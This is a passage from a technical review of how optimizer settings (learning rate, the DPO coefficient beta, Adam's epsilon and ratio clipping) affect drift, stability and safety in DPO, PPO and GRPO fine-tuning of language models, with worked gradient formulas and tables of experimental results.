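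The higher learning rate also improved accuracy on most of the tasks. Kim and colleagues found settings that improved safety with little or no loss in instruction following, but a developer who wants the best score on a narrow task may have to accept a less safe model.

These results don't refute the claim that optimizer settings cause much of the damage. Zhang and colleagues compared only two learning rates, and an even lower one might have preserved Mistral's safeguards. They also trained with LoRA, so the rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ applied to small added matrices, and the same rate in full fine-tuning would change the model's weights by a different amount. The Mistral result does rule out a single "safe" learning rate that developers can apply without checking the model.

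Zhang and colleagues' own remedy is to mix in safety examples equal to 1% of the task data. Their method, DataRx, selects these examples by comparing the sample refusal in each one with the chat model's current response to the same harmful request. It uses the model's internal activations to measure how much more strongly the sample expresses refusal than the response does, and picks the examples with the largest gap.

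At the higher learning rate, Llama 3 gave unsafe responses to an average of 20.2% of harmful requests after training on the task data alone. Adding random examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, raised this to 59.2%, while adding examples that DataRx chose from the same dataset lowered it to 13.7%. With Aegis, another safety dataset, the rates were 7.5% for random examples and 4.3% for DataRx. All of these runs used the same optimizer settings, but the unsafe rate ranged from 4% to 59% with changes to about 1% of the data, a much wider range than Kim and colleagues obtained on Dolly by tuning.

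## The DPO coefficient β as a disguised step size

The best learning rate for DPO depends on β, so Mahadik and colleagues varied the two together. This dependence arises partly because β multiplies the gradient of the loss, so raising β can lengthen every step much as a higher learning rate would.

Published descriptions of β contradict each other. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats β as the strength of a KL penalty, so a high β should keep the policy close to the reference model. *SP^2DPO* (2026) associates a high β with "stronger updates" and a low one with "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution". *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), which used DPO to train a model to detect paraphrases, found β = 0.2 slightly better than other values. It argues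 that a lower β weakens the preference signal and a higher one can make updates too aggressive. Either description can be correct, depending on the optimizer and the range of β.

### What β does to the gradient

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(βΔ). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the derivative of βΔ with respect to the margin Δ is β, so

∂L/∂Δ = −β · σ(−βΔ)

The β in front scales the whole gradient, and the β inside the sigmoid controls how quickly a pair's gradient shrinks as its margin grows. The table shows the size of this derivative for a pair the policy has got wrong (Δ = −30), a pair at the start of training (Δ = 0) and a pair it has learned (Δ = 30).

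| β | Δ = −30 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 30 | Δ = 30 as a share of Δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0057 | 0.005 | 0.0043 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.0047 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00000015 | 0.00006% |

At the start of training, β = 0.1 gives ten times the gradient of β = 0.01, but by Δ = 30 the two gradients are almost equal. Raising β strengthens a pair's gradient while βΔ is below about 1.28 and weakens it above that point.

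When preference labels conflict, β also changes where training settles. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) overlooks this when it calls β "merely" a multiplier that rescales gradients without changing that endpoint. If annotators prefer answer A to answer B three times out of four, the average loss is lowest where σ(βΔ) = 0.75. The margin Δ is then 1.1/β, which is 11 with β = 0.1 and 110 with β = 0.01. With noisy labels and enough training, a lower β therefore lets the policy move farther, as the KL-penalty description implies.

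### Starting gradients of related methods

Many methods related to DPO also compute their loss from the margin alone. For a single pair, the choice among these losses can change the length of an SGD step but not the line along which it moves the parameters. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* similarly finds that preference objectives in general share the same local update directions and differ only in scalar weights. In a batch, those weights also determine how much each pair contributes to the update.

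The differences in scale can be very large. IPO, for example, replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a target margin, (Δ − 1/(2β))². At Δ = 0, the loss's derivative has magnitude 1/β, so lowering β makes the first step larger. Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that a fraction q of the labels are wrong.

| Method | Gradient at the start | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β/2 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
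| cDPO with q = 0.1 | β(1/2 − q) | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| IPO | 1/β | 10 | 100 |

With SGD and the same learning rate, IPO's first step is 200 times as long as DPO's at β = 0.1 and 20,000 times as long at β = 0.01. Comparing them under those conditions would mostly measure the effect of step size.

SimPO has no reference model. Its loss uses the difference m between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token and includes a target margin γ, so the gradient with respect to m has size β · σ(γ − βm). This size varies from pair to pair even before training, because m does. With β = 2, γ = 1 and m = 0, it is 1.46. This is far larger than DPO's gradient, but the two aren't directly comparable because SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length. For a 200-token answer, SimPO's gradient with respect to the total log-probability is only 0.007.

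### Why drift can peak at a middle value of β

Kruzhilov combines the two effects of β in a simple model of when training stops. Suppose a pair stops moving once its derivative falls below some tolerance τ, which stands for gradient noise, learning-rate decay and the limited number of steps. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) = τ and solving for the margin gives

Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

The derivative initially can't exceed β/2, so for β below 2τ the model predicts that the gradients are too small for training to start. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the stopping margin rises to a peak at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines roughly as log(β/τ)/β, because at high β the sigmoid flattens early.

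To test this, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a four-billion-parameter chat model, on about 36,000 preference pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The runs used LoRA, with 33 million trainable weights, and SGD for six epochs at a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. In an initial sweep with five seeds, KL per token was 0.04 at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. In a denser sweep, with one to five seeds per value, KL peaked at a slightly higher β. The predicted margins in the table use τ = 0.0006.

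| β | Predicted stopping margin | Measured mean margin | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | dead zone | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | dead zone | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The clear rise and fall show that lowering β doesn't always increase drift. They support the formula less strongly. Kruzhilov chose τ to match the observed peak, so the peak's position doesn't test the formula, and the predicted margins are 1.7 to 3.7 times too high because they describe one idealized pair rather than an average. There is also considerable drift in the dead zone, where KL was 0.35 at β = 0.001, higher than the 0.29 measured at β = 0.02.

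The low-β runs may have needed more steps. Under SGD with learning rate η, one step raises the margin Δ by about η · G² · β · σ(−βΔ), where G is the length of the margin's own gradient. While βΔ is small, σ(−βΔ) is about 1/2, so the total increase over a run is about G²β/2 times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In Kruzhilov's logs, G was about 250 at the start and the learning rates summed to 0.91. The predicted margins are then 14 for β = 0.0005 and 28 for β = 0.001, close to the measured 16 and 28, without assuming any stopping tolerance. This G comes from whole batches and changes during training, so the close match is partly luck. It still suggests that the left side of the peak reflects the length of the run. If so, a longer run or a higher learning rate would shift the peak toward lower β.

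In this experiment, drift peaked at a β below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. Within that range, raising β reduced drift even under SGD, as expected if β acts as a KL penalty. A much smaller learning-rate budget could move the peak into the usual range, and raising β would then increase drift for values below the peak.

### Equal losses, different policies

The DPO loss depends only on the product βΔ, so a margin Δ of 100 with β = 0.01 gives the same loss, 0.313, as a margin of 50 with β = 0.02.

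Kruzhilov's two runs with matching losses and a threefold difference in KL used UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labeled comparisons. Both used the same model as on HelpSteer3, trained with SGD and LoRA, with four seeds per setting. Kruzhilov chose the learning rates so that β times the learning rate was equal in both. An AI judge compared the models' answers with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length.

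| β | Learning rate | Final validation loss | KL per token | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 0.5210 | 0.81 | 48.6% |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5219 | 0.28 | 62.4% |

The policy that drifted farther won about 14 percentage points fewer comparisons and scored slightly lower on a test of following exact instructions. Validation loss would have been almost useless for choosing between these settings.

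The size of the effect varies. On HelpSteer3, two runs with similar losses differed in KL by a factor of about 10, and on UltraFeedback with a three-billion-parameter Ministral model, the factor was 6 to 8. Both comparisons used a single seed. On HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset of conversations, KL differed by a factor of 2 to 3, but the validation losses also differed by up to 0.03 for part of the run. Matching the product of β and the learning rate therefore does not guarantee matching losses.

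Liao and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Mistral-7B with different values of β. Training curves and validation results on similar data looked alike, but scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench varied sharply. β = 0.01 did fairly well, and some other values left the model worse than before DPO. Mahadik and colleagues found an inconsistent relationship between loss and quality even among runs with the same β, so the difference in the loss's scale across values of β can't be the only reason it predicts quality badly.

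### The normalized loss

Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract the starting value of the loss and divide by β:

L_norm = (−log σ(βΔ) − log 2) / β

Dividing the DPO loss by β gives a loss whose derivative with respect to the margin Δ is −σ(−βΔ), which has size 1/2 at the start of training for every β. β then no longer scales the first step, but it still controls how quickly the gradient shrinks as Δ grows. As β approaches zero, the rescaled loss becomes −Δ/2, up to an additive constant, and rewards a larger margin without limit. Kruzhilov treats this as a limiting case, and in experiments it was less stable than any positive β tested.

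Kruzhilov does not claim that the normalized loss has a better optimum. Subtracting a constant from a loss and dividing by a positive number does not change how it ranks policies, so the same policies minimize both losses. SGD also takes the same steps under both if its learning rate under the normalized loss is β times the original. On HelpSteer3 with β = 0.01 and eight seeds, the length-corrected win rates were 54.7% for ordinary DPO and 55.5% for the normalized version, a difference well within chance. On UltraFeedback, the normalized runs reproduced the gap between β = 0.01 and β = 0.02, with win rates of 49.4% and 63.4%.

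The normalized loss separates runs that look alike under the ordinary DPO loss. In a shorter UltraFeedback experiment, the final normalized training losses were −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02. But these values are only roughly comparable across β. A margin of 50 gives −21.9 with β = 0.01 and −6.9 with β = 0.1, because the sigmoid has flattened more at the larger β. Reporting the margin and KL directly avoids this problem.

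Clipping can break the equivalence. In the HelpSteer3 experiment, the initial gradient norm was about 125β for ordinary DPO, or 1.25 with β = 0.01, and would be about 125 for the normalized loss. A max norm of 1 shrinks both gradients to length 1, but the normalized run has a learning rate 100 times lower, so its first step is 100 times shorter. Switching from ordinary DPO to the normalized loss under SGD therefore requires dividing the max norm by β as well.

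### When Adam stops cancelling β

To find where ε stops Adam from cancelling β, write each weight's gradient as β · h, where h contains everything else. Adam's averages of the gradient and its square then contain factors of β and β², and the update becomes

η · β m̂_h / (β √v̂_h + ε) = η · m̂_h / (√v̂_h + ε/β)

Here m̂_h and v̂_h are Adam's usual averages computed from h. β now appears only next to ε. When ε/β equals √v̂_h, the step is half its full size, which happens at

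β_crit = ε / √v̂_h

The step size is proportional to β far below this threshold, as in SGD, and does not depend on β far above it.

Training logs rarely contain v̂_h, but the gradient norm gives an estimate. If d weights are being trained, the typical size of h is ‖g‖ / (β√d), so

β_crit ≈ ε · β · √d / ‖g‖

Kruzhilov applied this to two AdamW runs with extremely low β, using LoRA and the default ε of 10⁻⁸. The last column follows from the update formula.

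| Run | β | Gradient norm | β_crit | Step as a share of full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 on HH-RLHF, start | 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 48% |
| Mamba-2 on HH-RLHF, end | 10⁻⁵ | 0.20 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | over 99.9% |
| Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, start | 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, end | 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 96% |

For the usual β of 0.01 to 0.2, Adam almost cancels the scaling. Even with the highest threshold in the table, ε shortens the step by only 0.1% at β = 0.01 and by 0.01% at β = 0.1. Kruzhilov agrees that this is why the coupling normally goes unnoticed. The dramatic results of the HelpSteer3 sweep therefore apply to SGD, while most DPO runs use Adam or a similar optimizer.

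The threshold may not fully explain the low-β runs either. On UltraFeedback, policies trained with AdamW and β of 10⁻⁶ or less stayed close to the reference model, while a run with β = 0.001 clearly learned. Steps at 61% to 96% of full size should have moved the policy much more. One possible reason is that a few weights with large gradients dominate the norm. Kruzhilov found that the root-mean-square gradient on UltraFeedback was about four times the average absolute gradient, so a typical weight's gradient was closer to ε than the table suggests. Using the average gives steps of roughly 28% of full size at the start and 85% at the end, which still seem too large for a policy that barely changed.

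Adam doesn't remove the β inside the sigmoid, and some of Kruzhilov's runs show its effect. They used the normalized loss, but Adam treats that loss and ordinary DPO almost identically at these values of β. On HelpSteer3, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, β = 0.002 produced stronger learning than β = 0.015. This fits the KL-penalty description, in which a lower β allows more movement. *An Empirical Study* attributes the weaker results of a low β to a weaker preference signal, but under Adam the first steps would be the same size for any reasonable β.

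### Does clipping make the coupling worse?

Kruzhilov remarks that gradient clipping can worsen the problem by shrinking gradients, which lowers √v̂_h and so raises β_crit. This is mostly wrong for gradient-norm clipping.

Clipping that is active at every step removes the leading β, like any other constant factor, before the gradient reaches the optimizer. A very low max norm could still bring gradients close to Adam's ε, but that would shorten Adam's steps equally for every β. The HelpSteer3 gradient norm is 125β, so a max norm of 1 clips the gradient once β exceeds about 0.008. Without clipping, the first SGD step is ten times as long for β = 0.1 as for β = 0.01, but clipping at 1 makes the two steps equally long.

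(A norm of 125β is about a quarter of the earlier minimum estimate for Kruzhilov's runs. That estimate assumed training of all four billion weights, while LoRA trained 33 million.)

In the runs where β is low enough to matter under Adam, a common clipping threshold has no effect. The logged gradient norms in the table range from 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.20, all below the max norm of 1 that Mahadik and colleagues used. Clipping could raise β_crit only if rare spikes crossed the threshold while ordinary gradients stayed near ε. For the Mamba-2 run at the start, a spike would have to be about 30,000 times the ordinary norm to cross it.

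Kruzhilov's related warning about ε is sound, because raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ raises β_crit a hundredfold. For the Mamba-2 run, β_crit at the start of training would rise to 0.0011, and a run with β = 0.01 would begin with steps about 10% shorter than normal.

### Methods that change β during training

No independent group appears to have repeated Kruzhilov's sweep, but methods that adapt β to the data offer some related evidence. β-DPO, an earlier method, adjusts β for each batch. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, reproduce its win rates for fixed values of β on pairs of answers with small and large differences in reward:

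| Difference in reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| Large | 7% | 28% | 31% |

With an adaptive optimizer, the scale of the loss cancels, so most of this pattern would have to come from its shape. Fan and colleagues attribute the pattern to β's uneven effect across pairs. A high β strengthens the gradients of misordered pairs and almost eliminates those of pairs the policy already separates well, so it filters the data. They derived this for SimPO, where pairs start with different margins. In DPO, every pair starts at Δ = 0 with the same multiplier, so the filtering can begin only once training has spread the margins out.

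Lee and colleagues go further and set β separately for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO (its ε is unrelated to Adam's), estimates how the policy would rank the two answers if it had trained with a slightly higher or lower β. It does this with little compute by mixing the raw token scores of the current policy and the reference model. The method then lowers or raises the pair's β if doing so would separate the two answers more clearly. The average β over the batch becomes the baseline for the next step. ε-DPO beat β-DPO and most other DPO variants on general chat benchmarks.

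Lee and colleagues describe varying β across pairs as adjusting the KL penalty, but each pair's β also multiplies that pair's gradient. A pair with a lower β therefore counts less in the batch at the start of training, even though the stated aim is to let the policy move farther on it. Adam can cancel a slow change in the baseline β but not a difference between pairs in the same batch, because such a difference changes the direction of the combined gradient. Dividing each pair's loss by its β, as the normalized loss does, would remove this weighting and show how much of the improvement depends on it.

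## Optimizer settings in PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO both include ratio clipping in the loss to keep each round of updates small. However, ratio clipping only takes effect after the optimizer has moved the policy, and in many language-model runs it never takes effect. Including it therefore doesn't necessarily make the learning rate and Adam's constants matter less in reinforcement learning than in DPO.

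### From rewards to a clipped update

In both PPO and GRPO, the policy first generates answers to a batch of prompts. A reward model or an automatic checker scores the answers, and the program stores the probability the policy assigned to each token. The program then converts the scores into advantages, which are positive for answers that did better than expected.

PPO trains a second network to predict the reward from each token onward, and a token's advantage is roughly the amount by which the outcome beat that prediction. GRPO has no second network. It compares several answers to the same prompt:

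A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here R_i is the reward for answer i, and every token in that answer gets the advantage A_i. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a math problem, and each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. If four are correct, the advantages are +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If only one is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

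Because GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation, rewards of 0 and 100 have the same effect as rewards of 0 and 1, even under SGD. The division also changes the strength of the KL penalty. As Lambert's *Lecture 4* explains, PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. GRPO therefore scales the reward but not the penalty, so a penalty weight of λ acts like λ · std(R) on the original rewards. If a reward model gives eight answers almost the same score, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the penalty is effectively 100 times weaker than with a standard deviation of 1. In that case, GRPO may also be amplifying noise.

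Next, the program computes a ratio for each token:

s = π(token | context) / π_old(token | context)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the answers. Training maximizes the average of

min( s · A, clip(s, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and δ is usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Depending on the sign of the advantage and the size of the ratio, this has different effects, which Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From log π to π*, set out case by case. These examples use δ = 0.2:

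| Advantage | Ratio s | Multiplier on the token's log-probability gradient |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | −5 |

The gradient vanishes when a token has moved past the limit in the direction that its advantage favors. A token that has moved the wrong way still gets a correction, which has no upper limit when a token from a bad answer has become much more probable, as in the last row. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) found that this was the most important gap in GRPO's clipping. The paper's variant, which limits the ratio in every case, outperformed ordinary GRPO on mathematical reasoning. Without such a cap, gradient-norm clipping has to limit the large gradients from these tokens.

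### Why the first update is never clipped

When training on a fresh batch begins, the current policy is still the one that generated the answers, so every probability ratio is exactly 1, which is within any clipping limit. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) points out that ratio clipping therefore doesn't affect the first step. With Adam and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, that step changes each weight by roughly 10⁻⁶ or less, whether δ is 0.01 or 10.

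Programs often split a batch into minibatches and go through it several times, and Lambert gives two to six passes as typical. With four minibatches and four passes, the policy receives 16 updates from one batch of answers. By the second update the ratios already differ from 1, and by the last pass many tokens may be past the clipping limit. The learning rates of these 16 updates also add up to 16 times that of a single update, so the policy can move farthest per batch in the same runs where ratio clipping is active.

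Ratio clipping also can't pull a token's ratio back once it has passed the limit. It only removes that token's gradient from the reward term, while updates for other tokens change the same weights and can push the ratio farther out. Adam's averaging can add to this because it keeps applying past gradients. If a weight has received a steady gradient and every token then reaches its limit at once, the weight still moves by a total of about nine times the learning rate with ρ1 = 0.9 and ρ2 = 0.999, or about twelve times with ρ2 = 0.95.

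Lambert notes that with one pass and no minibatches, "clipping never activates". *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used such a setup. It set a ratio limit of 0.2, but the batch and the minibatch both contained 64 prompts, so the program made one update per batch. Removing ratio clipping would have made essentially no difference to any of the 496 updates. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that this holds only if the program computes the old and new probabilities identically. If the old ones come from separate text-generation software, rounding differences can move the ratios slightly away from 1 before training starts.

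### PPO and TRPO with the same additions

Engstrom and colleagues investigated why PPO outperformed its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). TRPO explicitly limits the average KL divergence between the policies before and after each step. PPO replaced that limit with ratio clipping, which researchers widely credited for PPO's better results. But the standard PPO code also contained nine additions that the original paper barely described or left out, such as reward scaling, a different weight initialization, learning-rate decay, and gradient-norm clipping at 0.5.

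The researchers trained small networks to control simulated robots, using both algorithms with and without the additions. Each figure in the table is an average reward based on at least 80 trained networks.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
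| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions but no ratio clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The additions raised PPO's reward by 17% to 20% and TRPO's by 9% to 76%. Without them, the two algorithms were within 5% of each other on Walker2d and Hopper. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the additions matter more than the choice of algorithm. The Humanoid results support this conclusion less clearly. With the additions, TRPO scored 224 points higher than PPO, while the additions themselves raised PPO's score by 132 points.

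PPO without ratio clipping did about as well as standard PPO on Humanoid, slightly worse on Hopper and clearly worse on Walker2d. For the version without ratio clipping, the researchers' search chose policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than those of standard PPO, along with gradient-norm clipping at thresholds between 0.1 and 4. These settings seem to have had much of the same effect as ratio clipping. The lower learning rate probably contributed more than the gradient clipping, since Adam cancels most of the effect of clipping gradients.

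On Humanoid, the researchers also measured how far the policy moved between successive updates. The largest ratios in both versions of PPO regularly exceeded the limit, even though the loss was meant to discourage this. The average KL still stayed below TRPO's bound of 0.07. In PPO without the additions, KL rose during training, but with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell. The falling learning rate is a likely reason, though the two versions also differed in the other additions.

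The study provides little evidence about gradient clipping itself. Because of limited computing power, Engstrom and colleagues tested only four additions separately: clipping for the value network, reward scaling, initialization, and learning rate decay. They trained every combination on two tasks, with five random seeds and a search over learning rates. The last three additions made a significant difference. Gradient-norm clipping, ninth on the list, was not among the four. It was also switched off in the final settings for standard PPO on all three tasks, so it can't explain PPO's gain in the table.

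### Where ε enters Adam's formula

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) provides a stronger test of a single optimizer detail. It reproduced OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code, which trained GPT-2 models to continue texts in a positive or descriptive style. The original used TensorFlow, and the reproduction used PyTorch. With the same nominal settings, PyTorch's Adam changed the policy much more than TensorFlow's.

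The two libraries put ε in different places. In the notation used earlier, their updates are

PyTorch: η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

TensorFlow: η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε / √(1 − ρ2^t))

With ρ2 = 0.999, TensorFlow's ε is effectively 32 times as large as PyTorch's on the first step, 3.2 times at step 100 and 1.3 times at step 1,000. If a weight has a gradient of 10⁻⁵ and ε is 10⁻⁵ in both libraries, PyTorch's first step is half the learning rate and TensorFlow's is 3% of it. TensorFlow's version therefore includes a kind of warmup for weights with small gradients, and copying the settings to PyTorch removes it.

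To isolate the effect, the researchers recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's code and trained on them with three versions of Adam. The table shows the policy after two epochs.

| Measure | OpenAI's code, TensorFlow Adam | Reproduction, PyTorch Adam | Reproduction, ε placed as in TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
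| Highest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Lowest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

Moving ε reduced the KL by a factor of six and almost exactly restored OpenAI's result. All three runs used the same loss, with ratio clipping at a limit of 0.2, but with PyTorch's Adam, at least one token became 81% more probable.

In full training runs, the two versions of Adam performed similarly with the smallest GPT-2 model. With the largest, GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused bigger spikes in KL, up to 17.5 in one run against a target of 6. The weight on the KL penalty adjusted automatically, but it could rise by at most about 22% over 10,000 steps of its schedule, which is too slow to counter an early spike.

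The difference can also matter with a much smaller ε if gradients are small enough. With the common ε of 10⁻⁸, TensorFlow's effective ε on the first step is 3 × 10⁻⁷. A weight with a gradient of that size would move on that step by about half the learning rate in TensorFlow and by 97% of it in PyTorch.

### Learning rate and collapse in language models

Recent experiments on reasoning models test the learning rate more directly. In *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Melo, Abate and Gal trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems with Adam, no KL penalty and one update per batch. They compared two sets of optimizer settings over five random seeds:

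| Settings | Learning rate | Batch size | Result with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,152 | Stable but slow |
| Aggressive | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 96 | Fast at first, then collapse |

After the collapse, accuracy was well below its level before training. The same happened with two related algorithms. The experiment can't separate the effects of the learning rate and the batch size, because both changed together. A batch 12 times smaller makes the gradient about 3.5 times noisier.

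The researchers then tried to prevent the collapse with ratio clipping, making two or five passes over each batch so that the clipping could take effect. The standard limit of 0.2 did not help. Tighter limits made training more stable but lowered accuracy, and this trade-off was worse with five passes than with two.

The paper's own method, CAPO, prevented the collapse. It estimates how much each token's gradient would change the policy and drops the tokens with the largest predicted effects, fewer than 8% of the total. With the aggressive settings, CAPO needed up to 30 times fewer training answers than conservative GRPO on one benchmark. To predict a token's effect, CAPO has to assume an update rule. GRPO with CAPO worked whether CAPO assumed Adam or SGD, but the two related algorithms still collapsed when it assumed SGD while the model trained with Adam. In those cases, the gradient alone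 was not enough to predict harmful updates, because Adam changes how far each weight moves.

*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning rate at a fixed batch size. It trained four- and eight-billion-parameter Qwen models on about 13,000 math problems, with gradients clipped to a max norm of 1, no KL penalty and one update per batch. At a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the smaller model's accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps despite the clipping. At 10⁻⁷, training was stable but slower.

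Before the collapse, the gradient norm rose and a mismatch grew between the program that generated the answers and the one that computed the gradients. Rounding differences made the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate kept the mismatch small. Switching from bfloat16 to float16, a more precise format, did not prevent the collapse, although other researchers had treated the mismatch as a problem of numerical precision.

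One proposal is to keep the learning rate at 10⁻⁶ at first and then halve it at regular intervals until it reaches 10⁻⁷. For the smaller model, halving it every 204 steps worked best and every 125 steps also worked, but every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. Answers suddenly became about three times as long at around step 110. The suggested interval is 1.8 times the step at which this jump happens, but that rule is based on only two models.

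The collapse seems to depend more on large steps late in training, when gradients are noisier, than on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In the run that collapsed, that sum had reached about 3 × 10⁻⁴ by step 300. A run that halves the learning rate every 204 steps reaches the same sum around step 400, apparently without collapsing. A correction to the loss that limits the weight of tokens on which the two programs disagree also prevented the collapse at the constant rate. Adding the falling learning rate to this correction improved accuracy further.

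The right learning rate also depends on the algorithm. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) tested four rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ for three reinforcement learning methods, using the same Adam decay rates and a max norm of 1 throughout. The best rate was 10⁻⁶ for CISPO, which limits the ratio but keeps the gradient of tokens beyond the limit, and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the other two. Comparing the three methods at a single rate would have put at least one at a disadvantage.

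*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* shows that its method for stabilizing PPO also works with GRPO. The method divides the gradient by the size of the part that ratio clipping affects. Because this divisor differs between batches, Adam's own scaling would not cancel it. KL stayed near zero with this method on a question-answering task with a seven-billion-parameter model, while ordinary GRPO had large KL spikes and unstable success rates.

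### Whether a KL penalty still matters

The conservative GRPO runs and the slower Qwen runs were stable without a KL penalty. Cautious optimizer settings can therefore prevent collapse without one, at least in runs of this length on problems with checkable answers.

Melo and colleagues also tested whether a penalty could make the aggressive settings work. Only a weight of 1.0 helped, and it reduced accuracy. Rough arithmetic shows why smaller weights do so little. If the policy makes a token 20 times as probable as the reference model does, the penalty contributes about λ · log 20 to the multiplier on that token's gradient. This is about 3 with λ = 1 but only 0.003 with λ = 0.001, the weight in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. GRPO's advantages are typically around 1, so a penalty that small can hardly stop a sudden collapse, though it may slowly affect tokens on which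 the reward has no consistent influence.

Even when a low learning rate prevents collapse, it only slows the policy's drift and never pulls it back, so a longer run can still take it far from the reference model. This matters most with a learned reward model, where Gao and colleagues found that answers can get worse as the policy drifts, even while the measured reward keeps rising. In that setting, a KL penalty or early stopping is still useful at a low learning rate.

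### Adding ratio clipping to DPO

One proposal brings ratio clipping to preference pairs. Ordinary DPO makes one update per batch, so a ratio measured from the start of the batch would always be 1. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, therefore make three updates on each batch in a method called P²O. With h = β log(π/π_ref) for each answer, DPO's loss depends on h_w − h_l. P²O replaces this difference with

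s_w · h_w − s_l · h_l

where s is the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability at the start of the batch. The method also computes this expression with both ratios clipped to between 0.85 and 1.15, uses the smaller of the two results in the loss, and adds a KL penalty.

Clipping works differently in P²O than in PPO. PPO's advantage is a fixed number, so the gradient disappears once the ratio passes the limit. In P²O, h depends on the policy, so it still has a gradient past the limit. Liu and colleagues write that a pair beyond the limit contributes no gradient, but the formula they derive multiplies the DPO gradient by the clipped ratio, for example 1.15.

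Clipping removes a feedback loop that P²O introduces. Without clipping, an answer's gradient is multiplied by s · (1 + log(π/π_ref)). If the answer's probability has doubled since the start of the batch (s = 2) and is 7.4 times its probability under the reference model (log 7.4 ≈ 2), the multiplier is about 2 · (1 + 2) = 6. DPO has no such multiplier, so its gradient doesn't grow this way.

This helps explain the results for the smallest model, GPT-2, on the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs for which h is higher for the preferred answer.

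| Method | Accuracy | KL per token |
|---|---|---|
| P²O | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| P²O without the KL penalty | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| P²O without ratio clipping | 0.48 | 60.9 |
| DPO | 0.56 | 1.13 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the third row that clipping is essential for stability. This holds for P²O, but DPO also lacks ratio clipping and its KL was only 1.13. Clipping also did not guarantee stability. With five updates per batch instead of three, KL exceeded 60 and accuracy collapsed even with clipping on.

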